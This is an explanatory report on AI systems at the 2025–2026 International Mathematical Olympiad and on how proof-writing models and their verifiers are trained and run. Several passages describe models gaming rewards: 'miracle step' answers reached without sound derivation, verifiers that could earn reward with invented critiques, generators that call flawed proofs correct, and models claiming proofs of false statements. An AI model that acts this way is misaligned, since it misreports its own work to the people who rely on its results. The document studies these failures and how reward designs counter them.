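In July 2026 AI systems solved all six problems. dots-note-3.0, a model from the social media company RedNote (also known as Xiaohongshu), earned the perfect score that Richard Chen reported. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that the company submitted its solutions to the IMO organisers for grading and said the rules strictly prohibited human intervention.

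DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) explains that RedNote's developers built a scaffold around a version of the model, and that this system generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The official grading suggests that the final proofs were in prose, but it's unclear whether the tools included Lean. The 2025 models had no tools, so their results aren't directly comparable with RedNote's.

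Even less is known about the other perfect scores. Huawei announced that its assistant Celia had scored 42. Daily News' *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score* mentions "tool collaboration", a term too vague to show whether Lean played a part, and it isn't clear who graded the proofs. The investor Deedy Das said he had given the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, and that all four scored 42. It's also unclear who graded those proofs and what form they took.

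Nvidia's system scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) describes a more controlled test of public models. Cline, which makes a coding tool, turned off internet access and gave the models only a tool for submitting their solutions. The graders compared each proof with a reference solution and didn't know which model had written the proof. Cline cautioned that six problems don't give a stable estimate, since small changes to the prompt or a retry can alter the result.

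The 2026 problems were probably harder for most students than those of 2025. The gold cutoff fell from 35 points to 29. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) shows that two gold medallists from the team in 38th place each earned only one point on problem 6. Results at the very top differed less, with seven perfect scores among 666 contestants in 2026 and five the year before.

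The third problem of 2026 also contrasts with the third of 2025. Two players divide a stick. Liu marks up to n points on it, then Xiang marks up to n more. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns choosing pieces, with Liu going first. The question is how much of the stick Liu can guarantee. With one mark each, the answer is two thirds. Liu divides the stick in the ratio 1 : 2, and Xiang can do no better than halve the longer part, which leaves three equal pieces, and Liu gets two of them.

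For larger n, an obvious plan for Xiang is to keep working on the two longest pieces, either halving the longest or cutting it to match the second. Evan Chen (2026), in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, calls this a common failed approach and gives a division into five pieces for which all 32 ways of carrying it out fail. In the solution, Xiang instead looks for two groups of Liu's pieces with nearly equal total lengths, then cuts them so that the resulting pieces pair off. Two such groups must exist because there are so many possible groups. Liu does best by dividing the stick in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 and so on, which keeps the totals as far apart as possible.

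A system with a perfect score had to get past this false start, so "just do the obvious thing" no longer describes what AI can solve. This is consistent with Epoch's argument that the 2025 contest couldn't reveal the models' limits. AI has since settled open research problems as well. But the clearest description of how a system scored 42 involves recursive proof-writing and tools, so it remains unclear how much of the progress came from better models and how much from the procedure around them.

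A model can also solve some very hard problems in prose alone. BestHub's *100k‑Token Natural‑Language Reasoning Enables a 30B‑A3B Model to Reach Olympiad Gold Level* describes SU-01, a fairly small model that drafts, checks and revises its proofs entirely in natural language. It received full marks on the third problem of the 2026 USAMO, while humans averaged 0.01 on that problem and none scored more than 5 points.

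## How can a model be trained to write proofs that no program checks?

The published methods train one language model to judge proofs and reward another for writing proofs that the judge accepts. OpenAI and Google DeepMind haven't explained their methods, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in November 2025. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes and checks proofs entirely in prose. With a lot of test-time compute, it solved the first five problems of the 2025 IMO, according to the mathematicians who marked its proofs for DeepSeek.

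### Why a correct answer isn't enough

Reasoning models first became good at mathematics through training that rewarded correct final answers. Within a year, models trained this way scored close to full marks on contests such as the AIME, an American exam in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

Many olympiad problems have no final answer for a program to check. Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO, for example, asked contestants to prove that a certain line is tangent to a certain circle. Even when a problem has an answer, finding it can be easier than proving it. In problem 1, a model graded only on its answer could try a few small cases, guess 0, 1 and 3, and get the full reward without proving anything.

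Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, measured how often this happens. They gave two models trained on such rewards 146 competition problems that have final answers, and mathematics graduate students read the solutions. The models got 80.1% of the answers right, but only 39.7% of the solutions were sound. They correctly answered 13 of the 31 IMO problems in the sample, but all 13 solutions had flawed reasoning.

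Unsound reasoning can produce a right answer, as when someone simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to illustrate one of six kinds of lucky error. In another kind, the "miracle step", a model struggles for a while and then writes the correct answer without deriving it. The model has probably memorized some of these answers. When the researchers made a small model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems where it had made a miracle step, compared with 63% for its other unsound solutions.

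Stronger models reach correct answers through faulty reasoning less often, but they still do it. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the small model's correct answers had all come from unsound reasoning. GPT-5 got 29 of them right, four by faulty reasoning, and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini got 25 right, 12 by faulty reasoning. A reward based only on the answer gives a miracle step the same credit as a derivation, so training reinforces both. When the researchers instead rewarded the whole solution against a marking scheme for each problem, miracle steps fell by 71%.

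### Training the judge

DeepSeek started with 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, an online community for competition mathematics. The team favoured problems from olympiads and team selection tests, and more recent problems that explicitly ask for a proof. One of DeepSeek's existing models wrote candidate proofs. Its first drafts were short and full of errors, so the team had it revise them over several rounds.

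Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap got 0. A proof that relied on a published result without proving it couldn't get full marks.

DeepSeek used these scores to train a verifier by reinforcement learning. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then writes a critique listing any faults and ends with a score. If the experts' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier earns

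1 − |s′ − s|

as long as its output follows the required format. An exact match earns 1, and scoring a worthless proof as perfect earns 0. Hedging brings no advantage. A verifier that can't tell whether a proof deserves 0 or 1 gets 0.5 for writing 0.5, and it does at least as well on average by choosing the likelier of the two.

This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier can earn it with a false critique. Suppose experts gave a proof 0 because it divides by zero in its fourth line. A verifier that also gives the proof 0, but reports a nonexistent mistake in the second line, earns the full reward. Such a verifier could score proofs accurately and still write critiques that don't help anyone repair them.

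To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues added a check on the critiques, which they call meta-verification. Experts rated a set of critiques as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained a second model to predict those ratings. This meta-verifier checks whether the faults in a critique exist and justify its score, without having to solve the problem or mark the proof. A critique gets 0 if every fault it lists is invented, and 0.5 if only some are real. If all are real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it describes something wrongly or its score doesn't fit the faults.

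The verifier's reward became the accuracy of its score multiplied by the quality of its critique. In the example, a correct score given for an imaginary reason now earns 0. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained equally accurate. But both quality figures came from the meta-verifier, whose ratings had been used to train the verifier, so a panel of mathematicians might have found a smaller improvement.

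The meta-verifier is also instructed to accept a critique that finds no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. It therefore discourages only false alarms, so training has to rely on the comparison with the experts' scores to discourage missed errors.

### Rewarding the writer

DeepSeek could now train a generator, the model that writes the proofs, with the verifier's score as its reward. The team noticed that when the generator had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. So they made the assessment part of the task. The generator writes a proof Y, then a critique Z of that proof, ending with a score for its own work. Its reward is

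R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z)

Here R_format is 1 if the response has the right layout and 0 if it doesn't, and R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the quality of the self-critique multiplied by the accuracy of the self-score, 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is now the verifier's score.

The table works out the reward for a response in the right format whose self-critique has a quality of 1.

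| Verifier's score | Self-score | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 1 | 1 |

A wrong proof presented as correct gets no reward because the self-score is as far as possible from the verifier's score. Meta-verification doesn't add to this penalty, since under its rules a critique that finds no faults counts as sound.

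The formula rewards a generator for being honest when it is unsure of its proof. Suppose the verifier will give the proof 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The proof itself contributes 0.76p to the reward on average, whatever the generator writes about it. A self-score of 1 adds an average of 0.24p, and a self-score of 0 with a sound critique adds 0.24(1 − p), so calling the proof correct gives the higher reward only when p is above one half. A generator that correctly reports a faulty proof gets 0.24, but fixing the proof raises the reward to 1. The best strategy is therefore to find as many faults as possible, repair them and report any that remain. DeepSeek included the marking rules in the generator's instructions, along with a warning that the worst response is a wrong solution presented as correct.

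The self-assessment term also helps on problems that are too hard for the generator. DeepSeek's training algorithm samples a group of responses to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If every proof in the group is wrong, the proof scores are all 0 and give the generator nothing to learn from. It can still learn from the self-assessments, because responses that acknowledge the failure get higher rewards than those that don't.

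A reward of this kind would explain why OpenAI's model wrote "No answer" to problem 6. Alex Wei told Scientific American that the model "knowing what it doesn't know" was an early sign of progress. But other rewards, such as a simple penalty for wrong proofs, could produce the same behaviour.

### Labels without people

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and the experts needed longer to find them. DeepSeek first gave the experts several machine-written critiques of each proof, then automated their job. The automation relies on extra critiques raising the chance that at least one finds a real fault, and on a fault being easier to confirm than to find. If each critique has a 30% chance of catching an error, sixteen independent critiques will all miss it only about 0.3% of the time. Critiques by the same model aren't fully independent, because they tend to miss the same errors,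 so the true miss rate is higher.

The procedure for labelling a new proof is as follows:

1. The verifier writes several critiques of the proof.
2. The meta-verification step examines each critique that reports a fault, several times over. The critique stands if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets 1. The team discards the remaining unclear cases or sends them to an expert.

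In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in DeepSeek's quality checks. Those checks matter a lot because, from then on, the verifier's own output determined both its new training labels and the generator's rewards, and experts influenced training only through the scores they had given in earlier rounds.

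The proof generator and the verifier also share much of their training. In each round, DeepSeek trained the verifier first and then started the generator from the verifier's weights. The next round's verifier started from a model that combined both skills, and the final model both writes and judges proofs.

DeepSeek tested single attempts on 91 problems of its own, and its model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas. DeepSeek's verifier marked the proofs, which may have favoured a model trained to score well with it. The contest results are better evidence because people marked them, though they also depended on a long procedure of checking and rewriting at test time.

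### Other ways to build a judge

Once DeepSeek had released its model, other groups could use it to grade proofs. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used it to train SU-01, the small model that solved the third problem of the 2026 USAMO. They began with 8,967 problems whose answers a program could usually check. Then they switched to DeepSeekMath-V2 as the judge, which scored each complete proof 0 or 1. When fewer than half of the attempts at a problem passed, they turned the failed ones into new exercises, in which SU-01 had to criticise the old proof and write a better one. They also screened out malformed text before it reached the judge, so that SU-01 couldn't earn rewards through formatting glitches.

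In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave the judge more guidance by having Gemini 3 Pro write a marking scheme for each of about 5,000 problems, much as olympiad organisers do. A small open model then used the schemes to score proofs from 0 to 7. One scheme gives one point for an inequality, four for showing that a sequence is bounded and two for showing that it repeats. This partial credit lets training distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The resulting model has 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), less than a hundredth as many as DeepSeek's. It scored 40% on Google DeepMind's 60-problem proof benchmark without any scaffold, far ahead of other models its size.

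The labels used to train the judge can also come from different sources. *ProofVerifier* (2026) relies on agreement among several language models, with people auditing the results, which cuts the annotation work more than twelvefold. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label every step of 10,634 prose proofs, then trains a verifier on those labels that can read prose without Lean. It isn't yet clear how much the Lean labels contribute, because the researchers didn't train a second verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model. Still, the method shows that a finished system can use no formal verifier even if Lean helped train its judge.

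### Nvidia's simpler reward

Nvidia's system, which officially scored 30 points at the 2026 IMO, used a simpler reward than DeepSeek's. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) followed DeepSeek's reward design but raised the weight on the proof's score from 0.76 to 1 and cut the weight on the model's assessment of its own proof from 0.24 to 0. A wrong proof therefore earns 0 whether or not the model admits the fault.

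The self-assessment reward may have mattered less to Nvidia for two reasons. In the contest, a panel of verifiers examined every proof, so the system didn't depend on the writer's self-assessment. Nvidia also chose 9,597 training problems that the starting model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts. Most groups of responses would therefore contain both right and wrong proofs, and the model could learn from the proof scores alone.

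Nvidia trained a second specialist from the same starting model by supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward and simply teaches a model to reproduce example texts. Another DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, wrote the proofs and revisions. After filtering, the collection had 414,890 examples:

| Type of example | Number |
|---|---|
| Judging a proof | 236,360 |
| Revising a proof | 67,971 |
| Writing a proof | 58,543 |
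| Judging a critique or self-assessment | 52,016 |

Examples of judging a proof outnumber examples of writing one by about four to one. To keep wrong proofs from dominating, Nvidia discarded some of the critiques that gave a score of 0, which made the imbalance smaller. The writing and revising examples all include a self-evaluation. So Nvidia used imitation to teach this model self-assessment, although it stopped rewarding self-assessment in the other model.

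Nvidia ran the two specialists and the starting model on 30 development problems, and three outside models marked the proofs out of a total of 210. Counting only proofs that each model itself accepted in the first round, the fine-tuned model led with 70 points, against 47 for the model trained by reinforcement learning and 34 for the starting model. After all eight rounds of checking and revision, the model trained by reinforcement learning led with 180, against 165 for the fine-tuned model and 162 for the starting model. It also became a stricter judge of proofs than the starting model, even though its training rewarded only proof-writing.

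### The reports of a "universal verifier"

OpenAI has mostly described its reward by saying what it wasn't. The Hans India's *OpenAI's Experimental AI Matches Gold Medal Math Olympiad Performance, GPT-5 Launch Soon* quotes Wei as saying that the team had gone beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards". A little later, The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* reported more specifically that OpenAI was relying more and more on a "universal verifier", which automatically rates a model's responses even on subjective tasks such as creative writing, and had used it for the olympiad model. The article draws on The Information's account of GPT-5's development, which cites unnamed people involved in the work.

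The report is plausible. It fits Sheryl Hsu's remark about grading outputs that aren't single answers, and DeepSeek showed four months later that training with a learned verifier can bring a model to this level. But the name "universal verifier" is too broad to identify the method. It could cover a judge like DeepSeek's, a judge with a marking scheme for each problem, or one that has more time and information than the model writing the proof. DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that OpenAI used the same method.

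Shao and colleagues made a similar inference about Google DeepMind, calling its gold medal an "existence proof" that language models can verify complex proofs. This inference is also reasonable, but Google DeepMind hasn't confirmed that a language model judging proofs supplied its training reward.

### Are proofs hard to verify?

OpenAI presented the olympiad result as progress on "hard-to-verify tasks". Some observers objected that mathematical proofs aren't hard to verify, since Lean can in principle check them. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher reveals details of new AI model with potential performance leap* agrees with them. It quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's rule that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to automate, and treats the IMO as clearly verifiable.

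OpenAI's Noam Brown pointed out that proofs run to several pages and take experts hours to grade, whereas a program can check a numerical answer instantly. His colleague Hsu told Scientific American that proof-based mathematics "isn't trivial to evaluate". In the same interview, though, Wei called mathematics a good proving ground because it is "fairly objective", and said people agree about proofs more easily than about poetry.

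These positions are compatible, because experts nearly always agree in the end on whether a proof is valid, but getting there takes a lot of work. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) show that checking proofs is still much harder than checking final answers. The paper describes the current version of the MathArena platform, which uses a language model to compare final answers with reference answers. When the researchers tested this judge on past results, it was right 99.65% of the time. Yet they call verifying proofs written by language models "extremely challenging", and they note that model judges can be biased, for instance towards their own output.

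MathArena avoids having to check proofs by asking models to prove statements known to be false, so any claimed proof must be wrong. In the August 2026 edition, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, sometimes did. Dekoninck and colleagues don't test how either model learned its behavior, but GPT-6.1 Sol's result shows that a model can avoid false claims of success even where proofs are hard to check.

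OpenAI wanted methods that work well beyond mathematics, but success with proofs is only modest evidence that the same training would work for writing, strategy or advice. DeepSeek's method depends on the fact that a fault in a proof is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. This is why a second model could check the critiques and the team could eventually do without human labels. Many other tasks lack this property. A complaint that a poem is sentimental, for example, can't be confirmed in the same way.

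Even without a formal verifier, training requires a way to decide which proofs to reward. AlphaProof used the formal verifier Lean, while DeepSeek and Nvidia used learned verifiers. OpenAI hasn't said what it used. Unlike Lean, a learned verifier can make mistakes, and a wrong proof that it accepts earns the same reward as a correct one.

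## How do the openly described systems find a proof within the time limit?

Even a model trained to write proofs often fails to solve a hard olympiad problem in one attempt. The openly described systems therefore use extra test-time compute to write many proofs, check each one repeatedly, and rewrite the promising ones to address the criticisms (refinement). A scaffold, the ordinary program around the model, passes text between calls and controls when to stop. DeepSeek, Nvidia and a team of two academics have each published a procedure in enough detail to follow. Only Nvidia's system ran under a time limit at an official contest, which it met by running more than 500 chips at once.

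### Choosing the best of 32

The simplest way to use more computation is to sample many solutions and submit the best one. In *MathArena*'s evaluation, each model wrote 32 solutions to every 2025 problem and chose the one it judged best for human graders to mark. Grok-4 scored 9 of 42 points (21.4%), Gemini 2.5 Pro about 13 (31.6%), and GPT-5, which came out after the contest, 16 (38.1%). All three scores were too low for a bronze medal.

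Gemini's percentage doesn't correspond to a whole number of points, so it is presumably an average over several runs. Epoch AI credited the same model with solving problem 3 based on the best of four results.

Selection can't repair a faulty proof, so if all 32 solutions have a gap, the model can only submit the one with the least serious gap.

### Huang and Yang's loop

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, put the same three models through a loop of checking and rewriting. They did no training and turned off web search, code and all other tools. The loop works as follows:

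1. The model writes a solution. Its instructions put rigour ahead of reaching an answer, and ask for partial results if it can't find a complete proof.
2. The model reviews its solution and tries to improve it.
3. The same model, now with a grader's instructions, checks the solution step by step and writes a "bug report".
4. In an optional step, the model reviews the report and deletes any complaint that is mistaken.
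5. The model corrects the solution and returns to step 3. If it disagrees with a complaint, it rewrites the passage to make it clearer.
6. The scaffold accepts a solution that passes five checks in a row, and gives up on one that keeps showing serious faults.

Huang and Yang ran this whole procedure repeatedly until it produced a correct solution.

The bug report separates critical errors from justification gaps. Inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D is a critical error, because 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, but 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 0. The verifier skips everything that depends on the false step but still checks any independent parts. If a step only lacks justification, the verifier notes the gap, assumes the step is true and continues. The next rewrite can therefore address many faults at once.

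With this loop, each of the three models solved problems 1 to 5. Huang and Yang report a result of 85.7%, which matches 36 of 42 points, one point more than five complete solutions would earn.

Huang and Yang credit the improvement to the verifier, but the loop also gave the models more time to think. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for thinking in one call. It almost always used them all in step 1, since proving even a trivial fact can take a few thousand. Step 2 let it use up to 32,768 more before any verifier had seen the solution, and they noticed that the solutions consistently improved there. The comparison with the best-of-32 scores can't separate the effect of criticism from the effect of continuing to work on the same proof.

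It also doesn't show that the loop uses less computation than 32 separate solutions, which take up to about a million thinking tokens. If everything went right, a run would need only seven calls, or at most 230,000 tokens, but most runs don't go that well, and Huang and Yang don't say how many they needed. In their first experiments, they also gave Gemini hints to use induction on problem 1 and coordinates on problem 2. They later solved both without hints, using more computation.

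The best evidence that the loop works comes from the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students. When MathArena ran Huang and Yang's code on its problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 contestants, while Gemini alone scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd. The contest took place after Huang and Yang had released their code, so they couldn't have adjusted the prompts to suit its problems.

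The loop failed on problem 6 of the 2025 IMO with all three models. Gemini found the natural arrangement of 4,048 tiles and tried to prove that no arrangement uses fewer, which is false. Its argument assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares, but a tile can be to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right in another. Refining the details of a proof is of limited use when the statement itself is false.

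Huang and Yang found their verifier "quite reliable" but didn't measure how often it erred. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested the verifier's instructions on a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B, using 204 contest proofs of known quality. With a general-purpose prompt, only 18% of the proofs the model accepted were correct. With Huang and Yang's instructions, 58% were, but the model rejected 13% of the correct proofs, up from almost none. The 18% and 58% are low partly because few of the 204 proofs were correct, and because the test used a majority of five verdicts, whereas Huang and Yang require all five. Still, the results show how much a verifier's strictness depends on the wording of its instructions.

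### DeepSeek's pool of proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek trained both to write and to judge proofs, can also run out of space. It can write up to 128,000 tokens per attempt. Shao and colleagues found that on hard problems it often identified faults in its proof but had too few tokens left to fix them.

DeepSeek's first remedy was to have the model revise its proof using its own self-assessment, up to seven times, until it gave itself full marks. DeepSeek ran 32 separate threads of revision on each of 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist and scored the proofs with its own verifier. By those scores, the average quality of the proofs rose with the number of attempts allowed, and the proofs that the model rated highest were much better than the average.

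For the hardest problems, DeepSeek replaced the separate threads with a shared pool:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and checks each of them 64 times, which makes 4,096 checks.
2. The scaffold ranks the proofs by average score and takes the best 64.
3. It pairs each of these with eight of its critiques, chosen at random but with a preference for those that report a fault.
4. The model writes a new proof from each pair, giving up to 512 new proofs, which join the pool.
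5. The scaffold repeats steps 2 to 4 up to 16 times, or stops as soon as one proof passes all 64 checks.

Huang and Yang's loop works on one solution until it succeeds or fails. The pool instead keeps the best 64 proofs, so a proof with a hopeless approach drops out and the computation goes to other approaches.

Even a correct proof can easily fail at least one of the 64 checks. If each check wrongly objected to a correct proof 1% of the time, and the checks were independent, about half of correct proofs would fail. DeepSeek can tolerate these rejections because the pool usually provides more chances to pass.

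Mathematicians marked the highest-scoring proofs. Besides the five IMO problems, the system solved four of the six problems in the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and part of another. It scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest on which the best human score was 90. Every proof that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 checks, and on the unsolved problems the model could usually identify what was wrong with its proofs. But all the contests were over before DeepSeek released the model in November 2025. The team also measured the system's effort in proofs and checks rather than hours.

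### Nvidia's system at the 2026 Olympiad

Nvidia entered the 2026 IMO officially. Its scaffold received the organisers' problem statements and had no tools, internet access or formal verifier. It used three checkpoints (saved versions) of one large model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. These were the general version Nvidia had already released and the two versions specialised for proofs, one by fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning.

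Problem 2 shows the procedure well because it wasn't solved in the first round. It was fairly hard for students too. Two of the six British contestants solved it, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

In the first round, each checkpoint wrote 16 proofs from each of eight prompts, making 384 attempts. The prompts call for different approaches so that the attempts don't all fail for the same reason. With one prompt, the model has to find a few small lemmas that would make the problem easy. With others, it has to compare at least three routes, look for counterexamples to its own construction, or find a quantity that never changes.

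Each of the two specialists then graded every proof eight times, without a reference solution, on DeepSeek's scale of 0, 0.5 and 1. The scaffold accepts a proof only if all 16 grades are 1. None of the 384 proofs of problem 2 met this standard.

For the second round, the scaffold took the 16 highest-ranked proofs and sent each one, with up to eight critiques, to all three checkpoints. Each checkpoint wrote four new versions of each proof, for a total of 192. One of these received 16 perfect scores. The scaffold then stopped requesting proofs from the checkpoint that had written it, but let the other two finish the round in case they produced a better one.

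A problem can therefore end with up to three finalists, one per checkpoint. Each of the three checkpoints graded every finalist 16 times on the IMO's scale of 0 to 7, listing the milestones that a full solution needs and checking which ones the proof reached. The finalist with the highest average over these 48 grades became the submission, and ties went to the shorter proof. The official graders gave the submitted proof of problem 2 full marks.

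Moshkov and colleagues published how many tokens the system used on each problem. In the table, "tokens to the proof" is the total number the system had written on the problem by the time the submitted proof was ready, including rejected proofs and critiques.

| Problem | Points | Round | Tokens to the proof | Total tokens | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5.57 million | 218 million | 459 |
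| 2 | 7 | 2 | 227 million | 318 million | 670 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 106 million | 641 million | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 20.4 million | 231 million | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 36.4 million | 253 million | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 312 million | 650 million | 1,246 |
| All | 30 | | 707 million | 2.31 billion | 4,785 |

The proof of problem 2 took about 40 times as many tokens as the proof of problem 1. It also took 479 GPU-hours, or 20 days on one chip. Yet all four proofs that earned full marks were ready within 76 minutes of the start of their session. The system can write all the attempts in a round at the same time because they don't depend on one another. Only the rounds have to follow in order. Dividing the GPU-hours by the length of the sessions gives an average of more than 500 chips in use on each day.

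Nvidia's system received an official total of 30, one point above the gold cutoff. One British student scored 29, with the same marks as the system on every problem except the third.

On problems 3 and 6 the panel accepted no proof, so the scaffold submitted the highest-ranked one in each pool. The system had written both within 100 minutes and found nothing that ranked higher in the rest of the session, though it wrote another 535 million tokens on problem 3. The panel's scores were also too high, implying a total of about 32 points. A jury of three outside models later made the same mistake, giving credit for work on problems 3 and 6 that the official graders did not credit.

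Nvidia let the search continue after the deadline. In round 8, after nearly eight and a half hours, the system produced a better proof of problem 6. Human mathematicians unofficially gave this proof 4 of 7 points. Producing it took about as many additional tokens as the system had used on that problem during the contest. The system's solution to problem 3 didn't improve. More time can therefore help this kind of system on a hard problem, but progress is slow and doesn't always happen.

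### Which parts of the system mattered

Moshkov and colleagues tested the parts separately on their 30 development problems, and the outside jury again marked the proofs out of 210. One test compared ways of using more compute in the first round. In the table, "RL" is the checkpoint trained by reinforcement learning, "SFT" is the fine-tuned one and "GA" is the general version. The number after each label is its attempts per problem. Where the verifier accepted no proof of a problem, the points on all 30 problems include those for the best available proof.

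| First-round attempts | Points on all 30 problems | Points from accepted proofs | Problems with an accepted proof | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL 128 | 135 | 87 | 13 | 0.76 |
| RL 256 | 139 | 92 | 14 | 1.59 |
| SFT 64 | 121 | 43 | 7 | 0.80 |
| SFT 128 | 127 | 68 | 11 | 1.60 |
| RL 128 + SFT 64 | 159 | 98 | 15 | 1.55 |
| RL 128 + SFT 128 | 159 | 116 | 18 | 2.36 |
| RL 128 + GA 128 | 140 | 87 | 13 | 1.06 |
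| RL 128 + SFT 128 + GA 128 | 158 | 116 | 18 | 2.67 |

Doubling the RL checkpoint's attempts added 4 points. Spending about the same number of extra tokens on the SFT checkpoint added 24, although that checkpoint is weaker on its own. When the two were run together with 128 attempts each, the verifier accepted proofs of 18 problems, seven of which came only from the RL checkpoint and five only from the SFT checkpoint. Doubling the RL attempts recovered just one of those five. At least over this range, a model tends to fail on the same problems however many times it tries, so adding a differently trained model helps more than giving the same model more attempts.

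Refinement brought a larger gain. In the full system, accepted proofs earned 91 points after the first round and 160 after the second. Their total reached 167 in the third round and did not change in the remaining five.

Several more elaborate schemes didn't improve the final result. Moshkov and colleagues tested these on problems that the first round had left unsolved:

- **Sharing lessons.** After each round, the model summarised what all the attempts at a problem had taught it and used the summary in the next round. This was faster at first but ended with 42 accepted problems out of 51, against 44 for the ordinary method.
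- **Ranking by fewest zeros.** A single score of 0 often pointed to a real gap that the average concealed. Ranking proofs by how few zeros they had also sped up the early rounds, but ended level at 44.
- **Merging proofs.** The model combined the useful parts of four dissimilar proofs. One round of this solved 22 of 47 problems, exactly as many as refining one proof at a time, and 21 of them were the same problems.
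- **Triage.** Three quick judgments replaced the usual 64, and only the best 32 proofs went on to refinement.

Triage would have cut the initial judging by about 95%. The team looked at problems that the ordinary method had solved by refinement and traced each accepted proof back to the first-round attempt it came from. Triage would have discarded that attempt in 44% of cases. Experts graded 14 of the proofs that would have been lost and found 13 fully correct, while the other was for a problem with a faulty statement. A quick judgment of a flawed proof is evidently a poor predictor of whether it can be repaired.

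### How often the verifiers err

A verifier can pass a wrong proof (a false accept) or reject a correct one (a false reject). Moshkov and colleagues measured both errors on 300 proofs from the development run, treating a proof as correct if the outside jury gave it all 7 points. The "14 of 16" rule requires at least 14 of 16 judgments to give the proof a perfect score. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

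| Judges | Rule | False rejects (%) | False accepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 8 of 8 | 22.8 [11.0–35.5] | 31.6 [17.9–45.4] |
| RL | 8 of 8 | 64.2 [53.8–72.5] | 12.4 [4.7–20.4] |
| SFT | 8 of 8 | 69.1 [62.1–75.3] | 4.5 [0.6–9.0] |
| GA + SFT | 16 of 16 | 75.6 [67.6–81.7] | 3.4 [0.0–7.3] |
| RL + SFT (used in the contest) | 16 of 16 | 81.3 [75.8–85.0] | 1.1 [0.0–2.7] |
| GA + RL + SFT | 24 of 24 | 82.9 [77.5–86.7] | 1.1 [0.0–2.7] |
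| RL + SFT | 14 of 16 | 59.4 [48.4–69.0] | 17.0 [6.5–27.9] |
| RL + SFT | 12 of 16 | 30.9 [20.0–42.2] | 25.4 [10.5–42.3] |

The percentages imply that the set held 177 wrong proofs and 123 correct ones. The contest panel accepted two of the wrong proofs and rejected 100 of the correct ones. It rejects too many correct proofs to be a good examiner, but it suits a system that uses the verifier to decide when to stop, because it rarely accepts a wrong proof.

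After a false accept, the system stops writing proofs of that problem at the end of the current round, and the final panel can only choose among the finalists. The system then submits a wrong proof unless another checkpoint has supplied a sound one. A false reject mostly wastes time, because the correct proof keeps its high average score and so usually goes on to refinement. The system can still submit that proof if the panel never accepts anything.

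False accepts also become more likely as the number of attempts grows. If 100 wrong proofs each had an independent 1.1% chance of acceptance, the chance of accepting at least one would be about two in three. At 17%, the rate under the 14-of-16 rule, ten wrong proofs would bring that chance to 84%. The actual risk is smaller because the team deliberately filled the set with difficult, high-scoring proofs, and the verifiers can reject most wrong proofs more easily.

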